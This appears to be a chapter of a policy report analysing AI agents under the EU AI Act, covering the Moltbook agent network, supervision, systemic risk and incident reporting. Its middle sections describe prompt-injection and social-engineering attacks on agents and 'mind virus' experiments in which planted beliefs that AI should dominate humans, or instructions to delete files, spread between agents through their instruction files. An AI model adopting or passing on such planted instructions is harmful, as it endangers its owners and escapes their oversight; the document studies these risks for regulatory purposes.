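Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. The site is modelled on the discussion site Reddit. Agents post in topic communities, comment and vote, while humans may only watch. The agents use OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to its owner's computer and messaging apps so that the agent can manage files, run commands and send emails. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger began OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project. The owner chooses the model, which can come from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek or xAI, or run on the owner's computer.

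Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours and about 2.8 million by the time it was sold, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*. These figures are nearly meaningless. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* found only about 17,000 human owners for the first 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register millions of accounts with a simple script, and the site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person.

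*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) gives the best count of agents active on Moltbook. Its dataset of 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments, collected up to 6 October 2026, includes 184,909 agents that had posted or commented at least once. The number of active agents peaked near 124,000 a week around the launch, then fell by more than 90%. The site still received about 10,000 posts a day in October.

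Outsiders can't tell exactly which models these agents ran on, because the configuration files stay on private machines (*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, 2026). *Behind the Prompt* (2026), which covers the first 12 days, describes the accounts as typically running on Claude or GPT, but the mix may have changed since then. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, publishes figures for the OpenClaw traffic it handles. In late November 2026, its *OpenClaw* page showed that OpenClaw agents had used 498 models. The ten most used that month came from StepFun, MiniMax, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Nvidia, and StepFun's Step 5 Preview processed more than half of the text that went through those ten. The figures leave out owners who pay Anthropic or OpenAI directly, and they cover all uses of OpenClaw, not only Moltbook.

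*Behind the Prompt* found that a third of the early posts on Moltbook were exact duplicates and that about one in eight contained adversarial content. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,269 agents over nine days. Of the attacks it identified, 31.9% used social engineering (persuading the target to do something) and only 3.7% used prompt injection (planting commands in text that an agent reads). Adversarial posts drew six times as much engagement as normal ones, but this does not show that agents complied, since a reply to a scam may well be a refusal.

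Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents founded religions or wrote manifestos against humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) attributes these posts overwhelmingly to agents with strong signs of direct human prompting. Agents that acted on their own barely held conversations, and 93.8% of comments were direct replies to a post, with no further exchange. Agents were much better at following procedure, and *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) found that they ignored advice such as "stay on topic" until it became an explicit step in the checklist they execute. Anyone able to change that checklist could have influenced the agents far more than by writing persuasive posts.

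Moltbook's most serious known failure was an ordinary security mistake. Wiz's researchers took only minutes to find a key in the site's public code that gave anyone full access to its database. Schlicht had said publicly that AI wrote all of the code. The database contained 1.5 million agents' access keys, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which included keys to OpenAI accounts. An attacker could have taken over any agent's Moltbook account, or rewritten existing posts to plant instructions in text that thousands of agents were reading. Wiz contacted Schlicht on the evening of 31 January, and he closed the last hole a little over three hours later, but nobody can be sure that posts from before then are genuine.

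Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook and hiring its two founders, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026). OpenAI had hired Steinberger in February.

### Would tests of single models have revealed the danger?

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) call an idea or instruction a "mind virus" if an agent that adopts it then passes it on to other agents. Mind viruses do not seem to have spread on any large scale among agents on Moltbook, but *Mind Viruses* tests whether they could.

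In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared programming project for 30 turns each. The researchers instructed one of them to spread an ideology and allowed it only to send messages. A language model then read the agents' memory files and counted an agent as infected only if its file clearly advocated the ideology. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. In one of 20 trials, infected agents sent commands to the cloud service that hosted them. Harmless ideologies, such as a deep love of whales, spread more easily.

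Another experiment more closely resembled strangers meeting on the internet. An infected agent exchanged messages with an uninfected one, and both then lost all memory of the chat except what they had written to files. The newly infected agent then met the next one. These viruses contained instructions to do things such as write an advert for a cryptocurrency to a file, delete the owner's files or install software from an unknown source.

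The important file was SOUL.md, which OpenClaw agents have by default and which becomes part of the model's instructions whenever the agent wakes up. Of the infected agents, 88% carried the virus in that file and infected the next agent 55% of the time. The other 12% had saved it elsewhere and succeeded 17% of the time. The average is

0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50.

At that rate, an outbreak grows if each infected agent meets more than two others.

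| Model | Belief in AI dominance, in a team | Viruses that make agents act, in a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Did not spread | Did not spread |
| GPT-5.4 | Did not spread | Spread about as well as on Haiku 4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Did not spread | Spread |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spread | Spread |

Anthropic, whose staff co-wrote the paper, makes the model that did best. But the paper reports the weakness of Haiku, Anthropic's smaller model, just as clearly.

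The researchers also built a local copy of Moltbook, where a mind virus had to spread through public posts. The same methods failed there, because agents trusted posts less than direct messages and unrelated posts diluted the virus. Only a version that spread partly through an ordinary malicious program was moderately successful on Gemini 3 Flash. On the real Moltbook, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to start a mind virus but no evidence that any had been very successful.

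A conventional safety test of one agent would have missed much of this. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) notes that common benchmarks for agent security measure whether an attacker can take over a single agent, not whether the infection then reaches somebody else's assistant. GPT-5.4 would have passed a test for dangerous ideologies and still spread a virus that deletes files. But a provider could run similar experiments without other companies' help, because the teams and chains in these ones generally consisted of copies of one model.

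A provider can't find out alone how other people will set up its model. Agents without a task caught mind viruses more easily, and agents that believed they were on social media caught them less easily. A short warning about them in an agent's instructions made it almost immune, and some agents with the warning persuaded infected ones to clean up their files. The people who write the agent software and configure the agents make these choices. The simplest protection for Moltbook would probably have been one extra paragraph in OpenClaw's default files, which no model provider controls.

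The experiments provide much less evidence about populations that mix different companies' models. Viruses that the researchers developed on Haiku usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash too, so a virus can cross from one company's model to another's. Papadopoulos and colleagues still expect an ideology's content to be harder to preserve in a varied population. None of their results shows a danger that exists only when different companies' models interact.

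### The definition, clause by clause

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in one long sentence with three conditions:

1. The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market. The reason can be the models' reach, or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
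3. It can spread "at scale across the value chain".

The first condition applies in every case, but the sentence is loosely worded, and the third may apply only to the harms listed in the second.

The legal definition covers only risks specific to advanced capabilities. Moltbook's database failure had nothing to do with any model's capabilities, and the spam needed no advanced model. Mind viruses are a better candidate, but a danger that remains when a weaker model replaces an advanced one isn't specific to advanced capabilities, and replacing Sonnet 4.6 with the weaker Gemini 3 Flash makes the danger worse. GPT-5.4 was an exception among the more capable models, but this suggests only that capability is a poor guide to resistance.

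The Act's strictest duties may miss the agents most at risk. Six of the top ten models on OpenRouter's list are "Flash" models, a name developers usually give to smaller, cheaper versions. Some owners run their agents on even smaller models at home.

**Impact on the EU market.** Moltbook had fewer than 200,000 active agents worldwide, a tiny number next to the EU market, and none of the counts shows how many had European owners. Its small size doesn't rule out systemic risk, because "reach" in the definition refers to the models, and Claude and GPT reach far more people than Moltbook did. But the risk itself must have a significant impact, and a danger confined to one small site doesn't meet that test just because the model behind it has many other customers. The Commission could instead rely on foreseeable harm. Someone who had rewritten popular posts in January might have got agents to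 delete files or reveal passwords. That would have harmed the agents' owners, but it is hard to describe as a significant impact on the whole EU market.

The third condition is that the risk can spread across the value chain, a term the Act doesn't define. Article 25 uses it for the companies that supply, distribute and use a high-risk AI system, including those that provide its components. A flaw spreads down such a chain when one company builds another's flawed model into a product. On Moltbook, by contrast, text passed between agents whose owners had no dealings with one another. Moltbook was arguably part of the chain itself, because it supplied the agents with their checklist. On that view, a malicious change to the checklist would meet the third condition, but a virus that passed from agent to agent would not.

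Moltbook as it existed in 2026 was therefore not a systemic risk in the Act's sense, mainly because of the first condition.

### One shared model, or several different ones

Suppose that 10,000 companies run agents with access to their bank accounts, and an attacker discovers a sentence that makes one model send money to strangers. If all the agents run on that model, planting the sentence on a single web page threatens all 10,000 companies. If the agents are split equally among five models and the sentence works on only one, it threatens 2,000. OpenRouter's figures suggest that real agents can be heavily concentrated on one model.

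This pattern fits the second and third conditions well, since a widely used model carries its flaw into every product built on it. The first condition is again the difficulty, because obeying a stranger's hidden command is a weakness, not a capability. The best reply is that companies let only very capable models handle their money, so the harm depends on capability even if the flaw doesn't. Under Recital 110 of the Act, systemic risk increases with a model's capabilities and reach and is also influenced by its reliability and security, which supports this reply. The argument works if A's model is among the most advanced, but it is much weaker for company F's popular mid-range model.

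Harm that appears only when different models interact is harder to classify. In the hotel attack described earlier, three models that almost always failed alone succeeded together about one time in five, but only 1.8% of the time if any one of them lost its special skill. If A's skill at finding flaws matches that of the most advanced models, the risk depends on a high-impact capability, even though the attack also needs D's and F's models.

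The Commission evidently doesn't require the victims of a systemic risk to be part of the provider's value chain. The victims of a cyber-attack carried out with a single model are usually not the provider's customers, yet the Code of Practice treats such attacks as a systemic risk that every signatory must assess. The same reasoning answers the objection A might raise, that the harm doesn't spread along its value chain because the hotels are not its customers.

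The rush for spare airline seats, which ordinary models could cause, fails at the first condition.

### The broad reading and the narrow one

People who want the definition to cover interaction risk can point to its wording on reach and spread, which describes how harm moves through a network. It also refers to the capabilities of "models", in the plural, which might include what several models can do together. They can also cite Recital 110, which mentions "the effects of interaction and tool use", models that copy themselves, and events that set off a chain reaction affecting an entire city, and the Code's list of risk sources, which includes collusion between models.

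On the narrow reading, the risk must come from one model's capabilities. The definition covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, so reach and spread can't replace that condition. The definition refers to "models" in the plural, but that is the normal way to write a general rule. The recital's example of interaction is a model that controls physical systems or interferes with critical infrastructure, so "interaction" probably means a model acting on the outside world, not agents acting on one another.

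The narrow reading also fits the Act's design. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act tacitly assumes that one can draw a boundary around a model or system when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that responsibility can be divided among clear roles. Agents that meet strangers and rewrite their own instructions, as those in the virus experiments did, strain all three assumptions.

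The text supports the narrow reading's main point that interaction alone, however widespread, doesn't make a risk systemic. But the narrow reading goes too far if it requires one model to cause the harm alone. A risk can be specific to a capability without the capability being its only cause, and Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from the use of their models, which includes use with other companies' models. A provider therefore has to consider interaction when the harm depends on its own model's advanced capabilities, as it depends on A's skill in the hotel attack. When ordinary models cause the harm together, the definition doesn't apply and no provider has to assess the risk under Article 55.

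The debate over ESM3, an AI model that designs proteins, suggests how the Commission might read an unclear passage. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that its provider should have the extra duties because the model could help people develop biological weapons. They conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate it. The Act leaves unclear whether such a model is "general-purpose", and the Commission's guidelines point towards excluding it. The guidelines' rough criterion is that a general-purpose model used more than 10^23 operations in training and can generate language. ESM3 used about ten times that amount, but it generates proteins rather than human language.

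The parallel isn't exact, because that dispute is about which models count, not which risks. The guidelines are also not binding, and they say that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, the Commission kept to a narrow criterion for a model with a plausible link to biological weapons, so it is unlikely to stretch the definition for scams on Moltbook. It was more willing to read the Act broadly after the break-ins of summer 2026, when agents had attacked real companies. It might do the same after an outbreak among agents that damaged European businesses, but it would still have to connect the damage to the capabilities of an advanced model.

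## An agent built on another company's model: AI Office, national authorities and AI Board

The definition of systemic risk does not cover harm that ordinary models cause together, as in the rush for airline seats. Supervision then relies on the rules for AI systems, and which authority enforces them depends on who made the agent's parts. Article 75 of the Act, which the Digital Omnibus rewrote in July 2026, divides enforcement between the AI Office and the national authorities.

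### Four agents and their supervisors

The AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models, whatever anyone builds with them. The supervisor of the agent varies.

| Agent | Who supervises its provider | Who supervises a business that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's agent on A's own model | AI Office, with exceptions | National authority |
| Company B's agent on A's model | National authority | National authority |
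| B's agent inside a very large online platform | AI Office | National authority |
| Open-source agent whose user switches between three models | National authority, if the agent has a provider at all | National authority |

A's own agent is the simplest case. A cannot change its supervisor by moving the agent into a subsidiary, because Article 75 treats companies in the same group as one. The official text, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, makes exceptions for areas that have their own supervisors, such as regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. For example, if a bank trained its own model and built an agent on it to assess loan applications, the bank would answer to its national financial supervisor.

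Under the system rules, A must tell travellers that they are dealing with a machine and may not manipulate them in the ways the Act bans. These duties add to those A has as a model provider. The Office has stronger powers over the agent than over the model, including the power to order A to preserve data and documents and to impose penalty payments for each day that A ignores a decision. The Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, which seems to allow its use in a case about A's model. An inspection of the agent could therefore produce evidence about the model that the Office has no power to collect on site directly.

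The Office may inspect only premises in the Union. If A keeps its engineers and records in California, the Office has to rely on written answers and remote access. It also cannot use these powers to get the logs of the hotel's agent, with which A's agent negotiated, if another company built that agent on company D's model. It would have to ask a national authority for help.

B's travel agent runs on A's model. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that such an agent consists of two regulated objects, which may have different providers. B has the same light duties towards travellers as A had in the first case, but a national authority enforces them. That authority can inspect B and read its logs. It may also ask A for the model's technical documentation, which Article 53 requires A to keep for national authorities as well as for the Office. But it cannot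 test the model or order A to answer further questions, because only the Commission can enforce the model rules.

For high-risk systems, Article 75 offers a way round this, and the Omnibus left it in place. If an authority cannot finish investigating such a system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days. B's travel agent is not high-risk, so the authority cannot use this route. Suppose the agent starts to reveal customers' passport numbers to other agents, and B blames the model. The authority can act against B, but it cannot reliably find out whether B is right. If B is right, agents built on the same model in other countries may have the same fault, and their supervisors will be equally unable to find the cause.

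When national authorities suspect a company whose AI system the Office supervises, they can, since the Omnibus, send the Office a reasoned request to look into the matter. Within four months, the Office must announce that it will act or give its reasons for not acting. The scientific panel has no such right when the Office closes one of its alerts. But the request can only concern AI systems the Office supervises, so the authority could not use it for A's model in the passport case.

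If B's agent becomes a feature of a very large online platform designated by the Commission under the Digital Services Act, the AI Office replaces the national authority as B's supervisor. This happens regardless of who made the model or how small B is, even if the agent has not changed. Read literally, the rules leave the platform, as deployer, under a national authority, because the Office supervises deployers only if they belong to the provider's group.

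The Commission enforces both laws and may already know from its work under the Digital Services Act how agents behave on the platform. But according to a recital of the Omnibus, it may use information from one law's procedures to enforce the other only if the company agrees. It is also unclear what "integrated" into a platform means. An agent that a user sends from outside to post or buy things probably doesn't count as integrated. Agents supervised by the Office could then trade on the same platform with outside agents supervised by the authorities of 27 countries.

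The fourth agent is free software on the user's own computer, like the OpenClaw agents on Moltbook. On Monday the user connects it to A's model, on Tuesday to D's, and on Wednesday to company F's model, which runs on the same computer. The Act exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, involve banned practices or fall under the transparency rules. An agent that talks to people falls under the transparency rules, so its developer must make sure people know it is a machine. But that duty applies only if the agent has a provider. Somebody who publishes a weekend project may not be supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and so may not be a provider, and a private user is not a deployer.

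If A itself had published the software, which authority supervises it would seem to depend on the user's settings. On Monday the agent and the model would come from the same company, so the AI Office would supervise it, while on Tuesday a national authority would.

Neither could easily reconstruct what the agent did over the three days. The developer may not know who has installed the software. A and D would each hold at most one day's requests, and Wednesday's requests would exist only on the user's computer. The Act requires logs for high-risk systems, and a private user has no duties under it anyway.

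### When an agent is high-risk

A high-risk classification brings heavier duties and gives the national authority a way to get information about the model. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what its provider intends it for. The classification is often clear for agents with one job. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that ranks job candidates as high-risk, but not one that answers customers' questions and processes refunds, unless it becomes part of decisions on credit or insurance.

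General assistants are harder to classify because their providers intend them for almost anything. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026. Under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the materials show that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. If the Commission keeps this rule, many assistants that companies now advertise for every kind of office work would be high-risk, and their providers would have to narrow the intended uses or meet the full requirements.

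Some uses will be hard to classify under any guidelines. In a 2023 study that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The study predates the final text of the Act, but similar doubts arise for agents. For instance, it is unclear whether on-the-job training by an agent counts as vocational training. An agent that analyses leases might become high-risk if it does the same work in a lawsuit, because that could come close to evaluating evidence for a court.

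### Article 25: how a company becomes the provider

The company that builds a high-risk system may not be its provider for long. Under Article 25, another company takes over that role if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

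If a hotel chain uses B's travel agent to rank job applicants, the chain becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and B is no longer the provider of that system. B must still cooperate with the chain. The Omnibus specifies that this includes handing over technical documentation, telling the chain about known limitations and failures, and giving it technical access for testing. It also added fines for companies that don't comply. B has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that its agent is not to be changed into a high-risk system.

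This exception makes it easy for B to avoid the duty. Under Article 25, one clear sentence could be enough to leave the chain without B's help, even though a disclaimer may not keep B's own product out of the high-risk class under the draft guidelines. The chain would then have all the duties of a provider for an agent whose inner workings it doesn't know.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper about legal infrastructure for autonomous systems, describes a system built on another company's model as a stack of layers in which different companies hold rights. It argues that recording a downstream company as the owner does not by itself make that company responsible for layers it cannot control. Article 25 partly addresses this concern by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models, tools and services. The agreement must specify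 the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

Written agreements suit an agent with five fixed tools but work badly for one that looks for a new booking service mid-task, since it may choose a supplier with which no one has an agreement.

The rule on substantial modification has a similar weakness. The Act defines such a modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. This definition fits an update that a company installs, but agents can also change while they work, by storing memories or, like those in the mind-virus experiments, by rewriting their own instructions. Nannini and colleagues call this "runtime behavioral drift" and conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential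 requirements if nobody can trace its drift. The high-risk rules, including Article 25, start to apply to the listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, in December 2027. If Nannini and colleagues are right, no company could then lawfully bring a recruitment agent with untraceable drift onto the market. The rules cover agents already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

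To decide whether a company that changes a model becomes its provider, the Commission uses the rough test described earlier, a third of the original training compute. This test measures the amount of training, while Article 25 concerns the effect of the change. If B trained A's model further with 1% of the original compute, and the model stopped asking for confirmation before making payments, B's customers would be using a noticeably more dangerous agent, but B would not become the model's provider.

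Sun and colleagues show that it can also be hard to determine whether a company has changed the model or only the system around it. One of their cases is AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot app whose developers a court convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers because the components around the model had elicited the output. To make the same finding about B, a national authority would need to compare B's agent with A's bare model, and it cannot order that test.

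### The AI Board

After the airline strike, authorities in 15 countries might each have received complaints about a few travel agents, and the AI Office might have received some about A's. The AI Board is where they could notice that the complaints all concern one event.

Under Article 65, the Board has one representative from each member state, who serves a three-year term that can be renewed once. One of the representatives chairs the Board. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, attends as an observer. The AI Office attends without a vote and provides the secretariat. The Board has one permanent sub-group for cooperation among market surveillance authorities and another for the authorities that approve the testing bodies for high-risk systems.

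Article 66 gives the Board many tasks, nearly all advisory. It helps to coordinate national authorities, collects and shares expertise, and can issue recommendations and written opinions on its own initiative. Two of its tasks matter particularly for agents. The Board may advise on how AI value chains are changing and what this means for accountability, and it receives member states' reports on their experience with systems that contain general-purpose models. A national authority stuck on the passport case could bring it to the Board, where representatives from other countries might recognise the fault.

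The Board can also give the Commission an opinion on a qualified alert, and it receives the member states' views on alerts. The Office must inform the Board before acting on an alert but not when closing one, so the Board may never learn of the alerts on which a second opinion would be most useful.

The Board's influence is greatest over codes of practice. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when judging whether a code is adequate. If the companies and the AI Office agreed on a new version of the Code that covered interaction between agents, national governments would therefore have a say through the Board, though not a veto. The Board does not appear to have published any opinion or guidance on agents.

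The Board cannot order a company to do anything, demand documents from one or impose a fine. In the strike example, it could recommend that travel agents stop reserving spare seats, but each authority would then have to find a legal basis for acting against the companies it supervises, which would be difficult because none of them had broken a rule. The Board's recommendations are also weaker than those of the European Systemic Risk Board, which oblige the recipient to act or explain why it has not.

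Article 74 also allows national authorities and the Commission to propose joint investigations of categories of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in at least two member states, and the AI Office must help coordinate them. A joint investigation would suit a faulty recruitment agent sold in ten countries. It would not cover ordinary AI travel agents, but national authorities could still cooperate on those under the EU's general market surveillance rules.

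### Are the national authorities ready?

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. The Omnibus cites delays in setting up these authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Gardhouse and colleagues reported in the summer of 2026 that member states were still deciding how to structure and staff their market surveillance authorities. It is unclear how many of the 27 now have an authority that could investigate an agent, which requires much more than naming one in a law.

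Germany's draft law of September 2025 planned 100 full-time posts for the national body. The *Frequently Asked Questions*, an undated page from the Bundesnetzagentur, the country's network regulator, lists the single point of contact with the Commission among the things the regulator is still setting up. National authorities must send their reasoned requests to the AI Office through that contact point.

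National authorities compete with the AI Office for few specialists, and both offer modest pay. Gardhouse and colleagues put base salaries for senior technical staff at the Office at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR. A small country may need only two or three people who understand agents but would have trouble finding them. It could call on the scientific panel's experts and may have to pay them, though since the Omnibus no more than the Commission would.

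### Does the Act fit agents?

Lawyers and officials disagree about whether the Act fully covers agents. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission to clarify its position because the legal definition of an AI system might not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The Commission says in its FAQ that the definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are sufficient.

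The Commission has the better argument. The definition of an AI system includes "varying levels of autonomy" and outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. Nannini and colleagues find that agents meet every element of it. They regard the lack of a separate category for agents as a deliberate choice, which saves lawmakers from updating the law whenever the technology changes. The Omnibus has since added the words "Agentic AI" to the Act, but only in an annex that lists the kinds of technology that testing bodies can apply to assess, and the addition creates no duties.

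The more serious dispute is about whether the duties that apply to agents can work for them. Nannini and colleagues treat this mainly as a compliance problem. They think a careful provider can meet most of the requirements, for example by enforcing limits on an agent's access outside the language model, where clever prompts cannot override them. Gardhouse and colleagues think the problem lies in the structure of the law. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk agent to design it so that people can oversee it, but does not clearly oblige the business using the agent to carry out those oversight measures. The agent's provider also needs to understand how the underlying model behaves, and the information that model providers must disclose is not detailed enough for that.

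Both views can be right about different agents. Careful engineering could make an agent compliant if it processes invoices within one company, with fixed tools and a person who approves payments. The criticism by Gardhouse and colleagues applies more to agents that deal with strangers' agents, because no single provider can know in advance what its product will encounter. Better documentation from A would then help B only a little.

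Official guidance does not settle the matter. In its FAQ, the Commission says that the ban on harmful manipulation may require safeguards in the design of ordinary agents. Otherwise it promises to monitor developments and, if need be, consider strategies. In early 2026, Nannini and colleagues found no AI Office guidance specifically on agents, tool use or changes at run time, and the draft guidelines on high-risk systems have since filled only part of that gap. The technical standards may not fill the rest. Nannini and colleagues quote a report by The Future Society, a think tank, which expects the standards to "likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

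Nannini and colleagues advise companies to begin with an exhaustive list of their agent's external actions and data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. A supervisor that collected these lists from many providers would see where agents interact and which services they share. The Act does not require providers of ordinary agents to draw up such a list.

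## A failure spanning several providers' models: who reports it and who is held responsible

Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities (Article 73), and providers of systemic-risk models must report them to the AI Office (Article 55). Both duties depend on the company knowing what its own product did. When agents from several companies cause harm together, the cause may be known only to a company that has no duty to report it.

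### A constructed case: five water utilities run out of disinfectant

The following case is invented. It takes place in January 2028, after the high-risk rules for critical infrastructure have started to apply.

Forty water utilities in two countries belong to a buying group and use the same purchasing agent. Company B, the travel start-up, has moved into business software and built this agent on company A's model. Each utility runs its own copy, which orders disinfectant and shares a file of notes with the other copies. Each copy delegates deliveries to an agent that company D built on its own model. D's agent reads the level in each utility's storage tank through company C's software tool, which contains no AI.

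One night C updates the tool, which now reports volumes in decilitres instead of litres without labelling the unit. The first utility's tank holds 1,200 litres and its plant uses 200 litres a day, so the stock will last six days. The tool reports 12,000, and D's agent calculates that the stock will last 60 days. D's agent then tells B's agent to cancel all deliveries for the next seven weeks. B's agent does so and leaves a note in the shared file saying that the supplier has confirmed the pause. The copies at the other 39 utilities read the note and cancel their deliveries too.

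At 35 utilities, someone notices that the tank is running low and orders more by phone. Four others run out and shut off the water for two days. One notices too late, and untreated water flows into the mains overnight, putting twelve people in hospital.

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | Requests from B's agent, if A still stores them | What happened after its model answered |
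| Company B | The message from D's agent, the cancellations and the shared note | Where D's agent got its figure |
| Company C | Requests for tank levels and its own answers | What anyone did with the answers |
| Company D | The tank figure, the calculation and the message to B's agent | The note that spread the message to 39 other utilities |
| The utilities | Cancelled orders and empty tanks | Why their agent cancelled |

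Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands problem" and argue that duties to disclose information don't adequately deal with responsibility split among so many parties.

### Is it a serious incident?

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
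- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. By early December 2026 no final version seems to have appeared, so the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) remains the best guide to how the Commission reads the definition of a serious incident. The draft does not cover the reports that model providers must make under Article 55, although the same definition applies to those reports.

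The twelve patients make the event at the fifth utility a serious incident, because the draft counts an illness that needs hospital care as serious harm to health. The other four utilities are harder to classify. Two days without water is a serious disruption, but the draft also requires the disruption to be irreversible. Its examples include damage that means physical infrastructure must be rebuilt, the loss of records that nobody can restore, and the contamination of water, soil or air. A supply that returns after two days does not fit. If all five utilities had shut off the water in time, hundreds of thousands of people could have gone without it and the event might still not have counted. At the fifth utility, the contamination probably makes the disruption irreversible, which shortens the deadline for reporting.

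The draft also defines the other two harms narrowly. A breach of fundamental rights counts only if it interferes with them significantly and on a large scale. Damage to property must leave the property unfit for its intended use and exceed 5% of its purchase price.

#### The causal link

The draft uses a "but-for" test, which is whether the harm in its concrete form would have occurred, or would probably have occurred, without the incident or malfunction. The link between the incident and the harm can be indirect. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the result, and the wrong treatment harms the patient.

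D's agent meets the test, since deliveries would have continued if it had questioned a tank reading that rose tenfold overnight. B's agent also meets it for the 39 utilities that relied on its note. D might object that its agent calculated correctly from a wrong figure and so never malfunctioned. The draft leaves little room for that objection, because it lists "unexpected system behaviour" among its examples and does not draw a strict line between incidents and malfunctions. B cannot easily argue that another company's agent misled its own, because the draft covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include foreseeable interaction with other AI systems.

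Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the draft guidance for assuming that one system causes an incident through one event. They point to pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that raised prices by reacting to each other, and to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems wiped nearly a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. They also cite a cyber-attack reported by Anthropic, in which the attacker split the work into harmless-looking tasks for Claude. They want the guidance to state that unexpected behaviour can arise from interaction between systems, and to include harm that builds up over many events.

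The water case is weak evidence for their criticism. Every example in the draft does involve a single system, but the but-for test does not require a sole cause, and two agents pass it in the water case. The rush for airline seats is much stronger evidence. If thousands of agents each reserve a spare seat, the flights are full with or without any particular agent, so no agent passes the test and, under it, no provider has caused the harm. Courts have faced the same problem when two fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. They usually ask whether each fire contributed substantially to the damage, and the Commission could add a similar question to the final guidance.

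### Who reports, to whom and by when

**Company B** must report under Article 73 only if its agent is a high-risk system. For water supply, the Act's high-risk list covers safety components, and an agent that orders supplies is hardly one. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification treat several linked agents as a single system if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. A national authority could argue that keeping drinking water clean is such a purpose and that B's and D's agents serve it together. But B can reply that its product does purchasing. If B is right, nobody has to report the twelve hospitalisations under Article 73.

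Suppose instead that B's agent also sets the dose of disinfectant, which makes it high-risk. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, B must report to the market surveillance authorities in both countries as soon as it has established a causal link between its agent and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. For critical infrastructure, the report is due no later than two days after B "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. B may file an incomplete report first, and under the draft guidance it should do so if it does not yet know whether the damage is irreversible. Each authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must immediately notify the Commission.

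As deployers, the utilities must monitor a high-risk system and tell the provider about risks and serious incidents, as Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI* explains. The Polish newspaper adds that finding the cause may require logs, input data, update records and help from other providers, which is the main reason for allowing reports in stages.

If Companies A and D provide systemic-risk models, both must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay". The Code of Practice turns this into fixed deadlines for its signatories. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists those deadlines, drawing on the Commission's reporting template.

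| | Article 73: high-risk systems | Code of Practice: systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states ("widespread infringement") | 2 days | No separate deadline |
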